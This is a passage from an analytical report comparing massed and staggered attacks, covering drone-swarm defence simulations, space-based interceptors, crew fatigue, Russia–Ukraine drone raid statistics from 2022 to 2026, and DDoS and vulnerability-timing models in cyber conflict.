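Better allocation can make existing channels more effective, as the earlier comparison of good and random allocation showed. Researchers have recently tried to automate allocation. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated 10 to 16 guard drones protecting several sites against 8 to 12 intruders. In the simulation, a guard that intercepts an intruder is destroyed with it.

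The simplest tactic sends each guard after the nearest intruder, so several guards may chase one intruder while nobody chases another. A better rule gives one point for the first guard assigned to an intruder, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third, and subtracts up to 0.25 for distance. Covering a new intruder is therefore worth at least 0.75, however distant it is, while sending a second guard to one already covered is worth at most 0.1. The most advanced tactic uses differential games, mathematical models in which both sides steer continuously and each responds as well as it can to the other. The table gives Allen's estimates for intruders that make evasive turns.

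| Guard tactic | Intruders intercepted | Chance of stopping every intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Go for the nearest | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| Cover as many as possible | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Differential game | 99.1% | 96.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from covering every intruder, which needs no game theory. The results of the last two tactics differ by only about 11 trials out of 500. Because both tactics faced the same trials, Allen still puts the probability that the game tactic is better at 99.9 per cent.

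The intruders were easier opponents than the tactic was designed for. They could not see the guards, their evasive turns were scripted, and they were always slower. They also never outnumbered the guards, so the trials did not test whether a larger force could saturate the defence. Allen assumed that the guards' coordinator saw everything and could always reach every guard.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) simulates ten attackers against six defending drones. Its method repeatedly ranks the attackers by urgency and risk, then finds the best overall match of defenders to attackers. It intercepted 99.9 per cent of attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, and 85.6 per cent over another 5,000 with uncertain sensing.

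If each of ten attackers independently has an 85.6 per cent chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 21 per cent. Pandey and Muniraj found a similar figure in separate tests with slightly different settings, where 23 per cent of 100 runs ended without a breach. Replacing the overall match with a greedy assignment cut the share of runs without a breach to 7 per cent. Removing the method's risk prediction left the share at 23 per cent and made the calculation nearly seven times faster, so the prediction brought no benefit in these tests.

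Their mathematics also shows when massing matters. While the attackers are at least as numerous as the D defenders, the defence removes on average at least ΘD attackers in each decision period. Θ combines the lowest chance that an engagement succeeds with the share of possible engagements that the defenders carry out. Enlarging the attacking group beyond D therefore does not raise the minimum number removed per period. Once fewer attackers than defenders remain, the defence removes on average at least a share Θ of them. Pandey and Muniraj prove that the defence will eventually stop every attacker if Θ stays above some minimum, but not that it will do so before one reaches the site. The simulated attackers followed fixed rules of motion and were much slower than the defenders, whose communications could not fail.

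Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a program over 80 million simulated steps to choose targets for four weapons facing 50 drones. In 500 test attacks, average damage was 40.7 per cent of the maximum possible, compared with 52.1 per cent under a hand-written rule. The program also kept the weapons aimed at a target 67 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent under the rule.

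The gain might be smaller against a better rule, since this one ranked drones by explosive power and closeness to valuable areas but ignored how far a weapon had to turn. The drones also followed fixed paths, and Palmas leaves decoys and coordinated groups to future work. Even with the trained program, about two-fifths of the possible damage occurred, because four weapons could not fire fast enough to stop 50 drones, however well the program chose targets.

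Mutzari and colleagues study where to place defending drones before anyone knows where the attack will fall. They use security games, in which the defender commits to a randomised plan and the attacker then chooses the best reply. Suppose one guard protects two buildings worth 10 and 5. If the guard always protects the first, the attacker hits the second and gains 5. If the guard chooses at random, protecting the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, the attacker gains only 3.3 on average from hitting either building.

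The method divides a city into neighbourhoods, solves a contest between one attacker and one defender in each, and uses the results to spread the defenders across the city. On maps of 80 cities, usually with four drones on each side, expected losses under a greedy method averaged 2.84 times those under the new one. In six cities where security officials had rated the targets, the new method did 34 per cent better on average. Computing a plan took up to three and a half hours, so a city would need to do it before an attack. The attackers did not know where the defenders were and did not learn when other attackers had been stopped, so they could not exploit a gap that opened during the raid.

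### Interceptors in orbit

Limited capacity is an extreme problem for interceptors in space, because most are far from the launch site at any moment. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include satellites able to hit missiles while their engines are still burning. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) analyses a proposal by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 such satellites.

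A satellite in a low orbit cannot stay above a launch site. At an altitude of 300 kilometres it travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second and circles the Earth in 90 minutes, while the Earth turns beneath its orbit. If its interceptor can reach 500 kilometres to either side, a satellite that passes directly overhead covers the site for little more than two minutes. The defence therefore needs many satellites, passing over one after another, to keep even one within range at all times. The table compares two ways of arranging 2,000 satellites in 20 orbits against a missile whose engines burn for three minutes.

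| | Groups of five | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between positions along an orbit | 2,100 km | 420 km |
| Reach each interceptor needs | 950 km | 500 km |
| Interceptors that can reach one missile | 5, or 10 where areas overlap | 1, or 2 to 3 where areas overlap |
| Satellite mass if it fires 45 seconds after launch | about 20 tonnes | 855 kg |
| Satellite mass if it fires 75 seconds after launch | cannot arrive in time | about 2.5 tonnes |

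Groups of five interceptors can meet a small salvo, but they leave wider gaps, so each interceptor must fly farther in the same time. That takes a much heavier rocket, because the rocket must also accelerate its own fuel. Even spacing makes the satellites lighter but leaves some places with only one interceptor in reach. With Wright's spacing, an average of about two are in reach at 25 degrees latitude. If the attacker adds one missile, the defender would need another 2,000 satellites to guarantee one more interceptor everywhere.

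Two missiles fired together from a place with only one interceptor in reach would saturate the defence. If the second missile were fired several minutes later, another interceptor would have moved into position, because evenly spaced satellites follow one another about 55 seconds apart.

Booz Allen described satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms. Wright estimated that the fuelled vehicle that hits the missile would weigh 95 kilograms even without its main rocket. The company has said that details may change. The mass needed also depends on the type of missile. Against one that burns for five minutes, satellites in groups of five would need to weigh roughly 800 to 1,000 kilograms.

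### Decisions, mistakes and tired crews

Wright's two firing times differ by 30 seconds of decision time, which nearly triples the mass of each satellite in the evenly spaced arrangement. On the ground, too, the time people spend deciding uses up part of the engagement window. An operator who needs ten seconds to confirm each target can confirm six in a minute. If the system fires unless the operator objects, the four channels can make all 16 engagements, but with forty attackers on the screen the operator has an average of 1.5 seconds per attacker to spot a mistake.

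The risk of firing at the wrong target depends on the ratio of hostile drones to harmless aircraft. Suppose software recognises 99 per cent of hostile drones but also labels 1 per cent of harmless aircraft as hostile. On a night with two attackers and 200 harmless aircraft, it flags about two of each, so about half of the engagements would be mistakes. In a raid by 100 attackers with 20 harmless aircraft nearby, it flags 99 attackers and, on average, 0.2 harmless aircraft.

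Each automatic decision to fire is therefore more dangerous in a staggered attack, because fewer of the targets are genuine, but a person has time to check it. A massed attack leaves little time for checking. This is a reason to let operators change the degree of automation as the load changes, and to close the airspace early when they expect a large raid. The simulations in the four allocation studies contain only attackers and defenders, so they cannot measure the risk of firing on anything else. Palmas intends the trained program to advise a human operator, who can approve or change its choices.

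A staggered attack can exhaust a gun crew even if it rarely has to fire. If one drone arrives every hour for eight hours and the crew needs 15 seconds for each, it fights for two minutes but stays on alert all night. The resulting loss of accuracy can also matter more against a staggered attack than a simultaneous one. Suppose tiredness lowers the chance of success per shot from 0.8 to 0.6. If forty attackers arrive together, the number that get through rises from 27 to 30. If they arrive in four waves of ten and the crew can fire a second time at each survivor, it rises from 1.6 to 6.4.

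Automatic detection could let part of the crew sleep until an alarm sounds, but frequent false alarms would undo much of the benefit. Keeping one post ready around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three crews, or four to allow days off. The defender can rest most of these crews after a single large raid, but if raids come every night, it has to train more crews or leave some posts unmanned.

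## Drone and missile raids between Russia and Ukraine, 2022–2026

The war between Russia and Ukraine has produced the largest body of data on massed drone attacks. Russia launched around 55,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025, according to CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026). It launched at least 57,549 long-range drones from January to October 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). The Ukrainian Air Force regularly publishes how many drones attacked and how many it stopped.

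Two predictions can be checked against these counts. A defence that is not saturated stops a roughly constant share of the weapons in a raid, so doubling the raid doubles the number that get through. Once the defence is saturated, the share that gets through rises with the size of the raid. Suppose a defence can engage 300 drones in a night and stops 90 per cent of those it engages. It lets through 15 drones from a raid of 150 and 30 from a raid of 300, which is 10 per cent in both cases. In a raid of 600, 330 drones get through, or 55 per cent, because the defence cannot engage 300 of them.

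The test works only if the raids are otherwise alike, and in Ukraine they rarely were. Larger raids often used different weapons, had different targets, or met a defence that had changed since the previous raid.

### From monthly salvos to nightly launches

Russia launched about 510 missiles and drones in October 2022. A typical large salvo that year had about 100 weapons, and one came roughly every month, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (2025). By mid-2025 the average gap between large salvos was eight days, and the shortest was two.

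Russia also launched smaller numbers on most nights in between. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* found that Russia never went three days without launching a Shahed over seven months in 2024 and 2025. The campaign therefore combines steady, smaller attacks with much larger raids.

CSIS gives two averages for the size of Russia's salvos in 2025, nearly 300 weapons in *The New Salvo War* and nearly 370 in *Russia's Massed Strikes* (Jensen and Atalan, 2025). Jensen and Atalan wrote after a raid of more than 800 weapons in early September, but that raid alone cannot explain the difference. At one salvo every eight days, Russia would have launched about 30 by then, and adding one of 800 to 30 that average 300 raises the average only to about 316. CSIS may have left some of the smaller raids out of the second average, but it does not explain the change.

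*The New Salvo War* also gives two different peaks for July 2025. It reports 728 drones on 9 July, in what it calls the largest attack of the war, but 750 on 2 July. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* lists the month's peak attacks as 539, 728 and 597 drones, so 728 is the safer figure.

The size of the record attack depends on how long a period is counted as one attack. Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles on 13–14 May 2026 and killed 24 people in Kyiv, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). But Welsch's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, a newsletter that draws on a database of Russian strikes since autumn 2022, describes massive attacks on two consecutive days and counts 892 drones in the wave of 13 May. That leaves 675 drones for the rest of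 the two-day period.

The record for drones launched in 24 hours is 948. Welsch dates that raid to 24 April 2026, but Re: Russia's *A War of Attrition in The Skies* (2026) had already described it by 22 April and places it on 23–24 March, so the March date must be right.

Launch sites help explain why the largest raids last so long. According to Re: Russia, Russia had seven known launch areas for Shaheds in early 2025 and has since added at least two. One can launch more than a hundred drones in a single wave, while another can launch no more than 25. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst, thinks the sites could together launch up to 1,000 drones in a coordinated way, but the March raid took almost a full day to launch. He estimates that Russia spent about ten days preparing for that raid, during which it launched few drones.

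A raid that is staggered across Ukraine as a whole can still be a simultaneous attack for one defending crew. Spread over 24 hours, 948 drones average about 40 an hour for the whole country, but Welsch reports that up to 50 drones within 30 seconds are not uncommon during intense raids over the Black Sea. National totals are therefore not enough to tell which kind of attack a crew faced.

Decoys make up a large part of these totals. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) puts their share of large raids at 35 to 40 per cent. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) finds about 40 per cent across all raids in the last quarter of 2025, with a smaller share in small attacks.

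Decoys that the defence shoots down count as interceptions, so the interception rate overstates how well the defence stops armed drones. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were armed, and 886 got past the defence. Those 886 were 17 per cent of all the drones, or 29 per cent of the armed ones if every drone that got past was armed. The true figure for armed drones probably lies between the two.

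### What the CSIS regression found

CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* tries to separate the effect of an attack's size on interception from the effects of other factors. It covers 28 September 2022 to 6 October 2024, when Ukraine neutralised 84.1 per cent of the missiles and drones launched at it. "Neutralised" includes weapons that went missing, probably because of jamming.

The study uses regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to a result while holding the others constant. The factors included each weapon's type, speed, range, data link and launch platform, the number of weapons launched that day, and the number of different models among them. CSIS also allowed for differences between quarters of the year, to capture some of the changes in weather and in Ukraine's defences.

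The weapon's speed and type mattered most. Faster weapons and ballistic missiles were harder to stop. The rate of neutralisation had a small but statistically significant relationship with the number of weapons launched in a day, and no significant relationship with the variety of models. CSIS concludes that modest increases in volume matter less than extremely large salvos, for example of more than 150 weapons.

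Interception rates for large and small attacks must be compared separately for each type of weapon, because large salvos tend to include more missiles. As an invented example, suppose Ukraine always stops 90 per cent of drones and 50 per cent of missiles. On a routine day with 50 drones, it stops 90 per cent of the weapons. On a salvo day with 100 drones and 50 missiles, it stops 115 of 150, or 77 per cent. The overall rate falls by 13 points even though the size of the attack has no effect on the defence.

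The regression is least reliable for the largest raids, where saturation is most likely. Its data include 8,621 Shaheds, which made up over 65 per cent of launches, so the total was about 13,000 weapons, or an average of 18 a day. Days with more than 150 launches must have been rare, so the estimate for them is based on few cases.

The data are also daily totals, and in most cases CSIS did not know the launch times. As with the Emirati totals, a day with 160 weapons could mean an even stream or one dense raid. If Russia spread many of its larger attacks over several hours, the regression would understate what the same number of weapons could do if they arrived together.

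CSIS also notes that it lacked precise launch and target locations, could not match the attacks with the weather, and relied on Ukrainian official reports. It therefore presents its results as associations rather than causal effects.

### Why more drones got through in 2025

CSIS later reported a much larger change, with Shahed hit rates rising from below 10 per cent earlier in the war to nearly 20 per cent in 2025. The number of launches also rose steeply. This looks like saturation, and CSIS says that Ukraine's defences saturated faster as the raids grew.

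But CSIS's main explanation is that Russia changed its tactics. Drones flew on overlapping paths and arrived at staggered times, which forced defenders to divide their attention and use up interceptors faster. Upgraded drones also flew higher, where short-range weapons had trouble reaching them. If CSIS is right about the staggered times, Russia gained partly by spacing its drones out. CSIS does not estimate how much each change contributed, and could hardly do so without arrival times.

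The 20 per cent figure is also closer to a peak than an average. Jensen and Atalan report that Ukraine stopped about 85 per cent of drones and missiles combined. Since it stops a smaller share of missiles than of drones, it must have let through less than 20 per cent of drones over that period. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) gives a range of 15 to 20 per cent.

The first big increase in launches fits the constant-share prediction quite well. Between September 2024 and March 2025, Russia increased its launches from about 130 Shaheds a week to about 1,100, more than eightfold. Hits rose to about 110 a week, nearly ten times the previous year's average. The share of drones that hit therefore rose only from about 8 or 9 per cent to 10.

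The table shows what happened in selected later months. The 2025 figures come from Anokhin, and the 2026 figures come from Welsch's newsletter, including *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIII* (Welsch, 2026) and *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026).

| Month | Drones launched | Got past the defence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 102 | 2.6% |
| March 2025 | 4,198 | 377 | 9.0% |
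| April 2025 | 2,422 | 379 | 15.6% |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 723 | 11.5% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 989 | 18.7% |
| January 2026 | 4,442 | 750 | 16.9% |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 634 | 8.5% |
| June 2026 | 5,744 | 571 | 9.9% |

The share that got through varied widely but did not rise and fall with the number of launches, so neither prediction fits. In April 2025 launches fell by 42 per cent, while the share that got through rose from 9 to nearly 16 per cent. In July 2025 launches reached their highest level of the year, and the share fell to its lowest since March. In May 2026 Russia launched more drones than in any previous month, and the share that got through was less than half that of October.

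Changes in equipment explain this better. Anokhin attributes the rise in 2025 to targets closer to the front or the border, antennas that resist jamming, and cameras and modems that let operators steer drones around the defence. All of these could let more drones through in a raid of any size. Welsch credits the recovery in spring 2026 to better coordination and to interceptor drones.

### Large and small raids in the same month

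Comparing raids within one month removes most of the effect of changes in equipment. In December 2025 Russia carried out four mass attacks of 460 to 653 drones each. The table compares them with the rest of the month, using Anokhin's figures. The last row assumes that only armed drones got through.

| | Four largest raids | Rest of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 2,272 | 2,859 |
| Got past the defence | 172 | 714 |
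| Share of all drones | 7.6% | 25% |
| Share of armed drones | 14% | 40% |

Drones in the small attacks were about three times as likely to get through as those in the large ones, the opposite of what saturation predicts. Decoys explain little of the difference, since it is almost as large among armed drones alone.

Geography probably explains much more. Anokhin finds that the drones do best on short flights to places near the front or the border, and worst in large raids deep into Ukraine. Several crews get a chance to stop a drone on a long flight. So the comparison does not show that sending more drones at the same target would reduce the share that gets through.

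More drones still got through in larger raids. The four large raids averaged 568 drones, of which 43 got past the defence, while the other 27 nights averaged 106, of which 26 got past. The large raids used more than five times as many drones, and about 1.6 times as many got through.

Welsch finds the same pattern in 2026. Ukraine stopped 90.1 per cent of all drones in June, but 93 to 96 per cent of those in the major raids of 15 June, 2 July and 6 July. If Ukraine could have engaged only 300 drones in a night, as in the invented example, more than half of a raid of 600 would have got through. Welsch concludes that saturation attacks have so far been no more successful for Russia than smaller, dispersed ones.

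The same caution about targets applies to that conclusion, because the three large raids were aimed mainly at Kyiv, whose defences may well be better than those of a small town near the border. A fairer test would compare raids of different sizes against Kyiv in the same month.

The drones in a large raid may also be meant to help the missiles. Raids with more than 400 drones usually include missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones' more important purpose is to exhaust the defence. If so, saturation should lower the share of missiles that Ukraine stops. But Ukraine stopped 95 to 100 per cent of cruise missiles in the three large raids, compared with 79 per cent in June as a whole.

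Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 44 per cent on 15 June to 17 per cent on 2 July and zero on 6 July. Welsch attributes the fall to a shortage of interceptors. A decline from one raid to the next fits exhaustion better than saturation, particularly as Ukraine stopped nearly all the cruise missiles on the same nights. Ballistic missiles require Patriots, while other weapons can deal with drones. Drones can therefore overload the mobile gun crews without occupying any Patriot launchers, so the attacking weapons do not all take up the same channels in a layered defence.

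CSIS found that by October 2025 the monthly launches of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles no longer rose and fell together, and inferred that launches depended more on factory output than on any plan of attack. Monthly totals are weak evidence for that, because Russia could fire unrelated numbers of drones and missiles over a month and still time them to arrive together on the most important nights.

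### Faster drones and falling rates

Russia began using many more jet-powered drones in June 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and show the gap between launches and interceptions widening from then on. The July issue of Welsch's newsletter, from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), reports that the interception rate fell from 90.1 to 86.8 per cent that month, although the major raids contained significantly fewer drones than before.

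In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of conventional Shaheds and 66 per cent of the faster jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The lower rate against the faster type agrees with the CSIS regression, which ended two years earlier.

Saturation may still explain some of that difference, since faster drones give crews less time to engage them. Interception rates by type do not distinguish drones that a crew shot at and missed from those it never had time to engage.

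The published rates also cover different sets of drones. The October figures include only armed Shahed types, of which Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473, or 75 per cent. The rate of 83 per cent for the last full week of November includes decoys, so the eight-point difference does not show an equal improvement in the defence. The rates for jet-powered drones are easier to compare and rose from 66 per cent in October to 77.4 per cent in that week, according to UA.News.

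UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026) reports that the Air Force counted 4,455 conventional Shaheds and decoys and 2,688 jet-powered drones destroyed, a total of 7,143. The General Staff's rates imply a similar number of jet-powered drones destroyed, about 2,590. Nearly all of the gap between the General Staff's 4,859 and the Air Force's 7,143 therefore comes from the conventional drones and decoys, most likely because only the Air Force counted decoys.

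Welsch reports that his totals differ from CSIS's by 1.6 per cent over more than two years, and from other open sources by less than 10 per cent. This is good evidence that analysts have copied and sorted the reports carefully, but little evidence that the reports are true, because CSIS and Welsch both start from Ukrainian official figures. Even simple totals can differ; for May 2026, Welsch counts 7,503 drones and Frontliner counts 8,150.

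Two errors could bias the test. Welsch suspects that Ukraine under-reports interceptions during the most intense attacks, which would make large raids look more successful than they were. He puts the possible error at less than 5 per cent. Anokhin counts every drone that Ukraine did not stop as a hit, but a drone that gets past the defence may miss. In October 2025, 1,077 drones got past and hit 979 places, while in May 2026, 634 got past and hit 458.

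### Ukraine's raids on Russia

March 2026 was the first month in which Ukraine launched more long-range drones than Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) adds up the daily reports of the Russian Defence Ministry, which claimed to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones from January to November. The highest monthly claim was 19,000, in October.

The ministry claimed 1,336 on the night of 16 November and a record 1,441 the next night. Those two nights and two other large raids, on 13 and 28 November, account for a third of the month's total. On the other 26 nights the ministry claimed an average of about 400. Ukraine, like Russia, attacks nightly and makes some raids much larger than the rest.

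Nobody has independently verified these numbers. Ukraine does not usually say how many drones it launched, and Russia does not say how many got through, so outsiders cannot calculate an interception rate for either night.

The raids were also spread over many hours and a wide area. Russia's claim of 1,441 downed drones covers the twelve hours from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., according to Shorouk News (2026), and more than 20 regions and territories, according to NDTV Profit's *1,441 Ukrainian Drones Downed Overnight Over Russian Regions, Russia Claims* (2026). That averages 120 drones an hour for the whole country, or about six an hour per region, but the drones were not evenly spread, since more than half were heading for Moscow.

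Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that about 600 drones flew towards the Moscow region on the first night and 800 on the second, and that 191 and 321 of them were stopped on the approaches to the city. If he is right, those drones had already passed the outer defences, which therefore stopped at most 68 per cent on the first night and 60 per cent on the second. The larger raid may have overwhelmed the outer defences, they may have been short of interceptors after the first night, or the drones may have taken different routes. The comparison is rough, because Sobyanin's totals are round numbers and he had a reason to sound reassuring.

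In Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026), Thomas Withington, an air-defence specialist at RUSI, estimates that as a general rule 10 per cent of drones get through and hit their targets, so launching more means more hits. By his rule, if Russia really shot down 1,441, Ukraine launched about 1,600 and about 160 got through.

Withington's rule restates the constant-share prediction, so it cannot be evidence against saturation. In Anokhin's figures, the monthly share of Russian drones that got past Ukraine's defence ranged from under 3 per cent to almost 19 per cent within one year. Ten per cent may be a reasonable average over a long war, but it does not reliably predict what share will get through in any one raid.

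Withington also thinks Ukraine has learned from years of raids how Russia's air defences work, which makes them easier to get past. Welsch, who has analysed more than 1,500 successful Ukrainian strikes since 2023, attributes their success to longer range, better weapons and constant attacks on the air defences themselves. Re: Russia estimates that Russia has probably lost at least 1,300 air-defence systems since the invasion began. If the losses are close to that, the drones of November 2026 met a weaker defence than the same number would have met in a single raid at the start.

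### Physical damage

The number of drones and missiles that get past a defence is a poor guide to the damage they do. In January 2026, 820 Russian drones and missiles got past Ukraine's defence, down from 1,052 in December, yet Ukraine suffered its worst power, water and heating failures of the war. Welsch attributes these failures to months of attacks on the energy network that were too frequent for repair crews to keep up. On 31 January two power lines failed, though neither was attacked that night, and the damaged grid shut down in stages across several regions.

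Attacks on the grid that came days or weeks apart still added up if the next one arrived before repairs were finished. Air defences may reload completely between two raids while a power station is still only half repaired. CSIS describes Russia returning several times to the same substations, which slows repairs and uses up spare parts.

Warhead size also matters. A Shahed carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, while the missiles Welsch counts carry 400 to 500. Fewer drones got through in May 2026 than in April, but the explosive load that got through rose from 44 to 60 tonnes because Russia fired more missiles.

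CSIS counted 358 reports of damage in Ukraine's regions in 2023, 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025. Most of the increase was near the fighting. The typical front-line region recorded damage on two days a month in 2023 and 12 in 2025, while the typical region in the rear went from two days to three. Because CSIS counts days with damage, a day with one broken roof counts the same as a day with a destroyed power station. Frequent small attacks therefore score higher than rare large ones that do the same total harm.

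Damage in Russia is harder to judge. President Zelensky claimed in November 2026 that Ukrainian attacks had disabled more than 55 per cent of Russia's oil-refining capacity. According to iefimerida, nobody has confirmed this, and Russian authorities rarely publish details of damage.

### Fatigue and pressure

Some attacks do not seem intended to overload the defence. The head of the Kharkiv region, Oleh Syniehubov, said in June 2026 that Russia was launching one or two drones at a time to keep the air-raid alert going around the clock. If, for illustration, each drone kept an alert going for an hour, 24 drones arriving one after another could keep a city under alert for a whole day, but only for an hour if they arrived together.

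This is the most staggered attack possible and, by the usual measure, the easiest to defeat. Even if Ukraine shot down every one of these drones, people would still lose sleep and crews would still have to stay at their posts. The effect may weaken as people get used to the attacks. Frontliner reports that few civilians now respond to Shahed alerts. People who ignore the alerts sleep better but are in more danger from the drones that get through.

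Jensen and Atalan also consider hits and pressure separately. They find Russia's salvos inefficient when measured by the share of weapons that get through, but argue that nightly sirens and explosions wear down morale, exhaust the defenders and make Ukraine's allies doubt whether they can keep up their support. They do not measure morale, so this part of their case is more a judgement about Russia's aims than a finding about results.

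CSIS concluded in 2026 that the strikes had not broken Ukraine's political cohesion or forced a quick settlement, but had put recurring strain on air defence, repairs, energy supply and civilian life. It is hard to tell whether large raids or constant small ones caused more of this strain, because Ukraine has faced both at once since at least 2025.

Russia may also time its large raids for political reasons. It launched over 6,300 drones and missiles in July 2025 but only about 3,300 in August, while it was negotiating with President Trump, and left 38 days between major salvos. Jensen and Atalan think Russia wanted to keep massive raids out of the headlines during the talks. The Institute for Science and International Security considered other causes, including Ukrainian attacks on component factories, supply problems, and preparation for an especially large strike. In early September, after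 the talks, Russia launched its largest raid of the war up to then, which is consistent with both a political pause and a month spent building up stocks.

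## Cyber attacks: overload, disclosure and software agents

A drone takes hours to reach a distant city and works only once, while a program can reach a computer on another continent in a fraction of a second, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. Software agents can therefore arrive together, without the differences in flight time that spread out the arrivals in a drone raid.

Many cyber attacks depend on a flaw in the target's software. Once someone discovers the flaw, the software's maker can repair it for every user, including organisations that the attacker has not yet reached. Organisations with separate networks and staff thus share a defence if they run the same software.

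Suppose a flaw would let an attacker into 100 organisations, and the first attacks reveal it. An attack on all 100 at once succeeds everywhere. If the attacker instead tries a different ten each week, and half of the organisations that are still vulnerable install the repair each week, only about 20 attacks succeed. If a tenth install it each week, about 65 do. Repairs are often slow. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a study in which about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month.

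### Flooding a server

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers send a target more traffic than it can handle, so its real users cannot get through. The attack does not require a secret flaw in the target. The computers usually belong to a botnet, a network of devices that an attacker has infected and controls.

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and its users send 500. If a botnet adds 9,500 a second for one minute, the server can answer only one request in ten, so nine users in ten get no reply. If the botnet spreads the same number of requests over 20 minutes, it adds 475 a second and the server can answer everyone. This is a simple case of saturation, similar to the problem of busy telephone lines behind Erlang's loss formula. A filter that removed 95 per cent of the hostile requests in the one-minute attack would also reduce them to 475 a second, and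 the server could again answer every user.

In November 2025 a botnet called AISURU/Kimwolf sent a flood of traffic that peaked at 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it lasted 35 seconds and that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, detected and blocked it automatically. According to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare mitigates record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack in Q4 2025*, the botnet consisted mainly of infected Android TV devices.

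Cloudflare (2026) estimates that a hundred gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. The November flood peaked at 314 times that rate, but this was about 6 per cent of the 500 terabits per second that Cloudflare's network could carry by mid-2026. Even if the flood held its peak for all 35 seconds, its traffic, spread over a day, would have averaged less than 13 gigabits per second.

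Most attacks are far smaller. In the first half of 2026, almost 97 per cent of the attacks that Cloudflare measured by network traffic stayed below 500 megabits per second, though 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a single server. More than 90 per cent ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare argues that people cannot respond in time and that only automatic protection works. The company sells such protection, but 35 seconds does leave an analyst almost no time to act. The disruption can continue for hours or days after the attack ends.

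A botnet can also be reused after an attack, unlike a stock of missiles, so the attacker can repeat a simultaneous attack without dividing the botnet. A botnet that can send 60 units of traffic against a defence with a capacity of 20 exceeds that capacity by 40 every time it attacks. AISURU/Kimwolf's operators repeated such attacks in a campaign that began in December 2025, with attacks averaging 4 terabits per second.

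Repeated attacks expose the infected devices. Cloudflare shares their addresses with more than 800 networks, which can then disconnect them. Defenders also have to keep adding capacity, because the record attack peak rose from 7.3 terabits per second in May 2025 (Cloudflare, *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*) to more than four times that in November.

Simultaneous attacks on different targets do not necessarily strain the same defence. Within 72 hours of the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, activist hackers claimed 149 denial-of-service attacks on 110 organisations in 16 countries, according to researchers cited by Cloudflare. Even if all the claims were true, the attacks would have overloaded a common defence only where the targets shared a network or a protection company.

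### Stealth, persistence and when to act

Axelrod and Iliev extend Axelrod's 1979 model of surprise to attacks that do depend on a secret flaw. They define a resource as a means of exploiting a flaw in a particular target. Its stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its persistence, P, is that probability if the attacker leaves it unused.

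As in the 1979 model, the attacker waits for the stakes to reach a threshold. If f is the chance that they do so in a given year and G is their average value when they do, the resource is worth:

V = f × (G + wSV) + (1 − f) × wPV

Here w discounts the future. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.

With stakes of s today, using the resource is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV. The attacker should therefore act when:

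s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker puts at risk by acting. High persistence increases it, because an unused resource will probably still work next year. High stealth reduces it, because the resource is more likely to survive use and be available again.

In the article's main example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. Stealth is half of persistence in the first three rows of the table, and persistence is fixed at 0.8 in the last three.

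| Persistence | Stealth | Act when the stakes reach | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.5 |

Rare but very high stakes also favour waiting. If the six levels of stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4 should wait for one of the top three levels instead of the top four. A criminal who steals card numbers faces much the same stakes every day, so he has no reason to wait.

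The market for undisclosed flaws, by contrast, gives an attacker reason to use a saved flaw sooner. As more people search for flaws to sell, someone else is more likely to find the one the attacker is saving, which lowers its persistence.

### Stuxnet and three other cases

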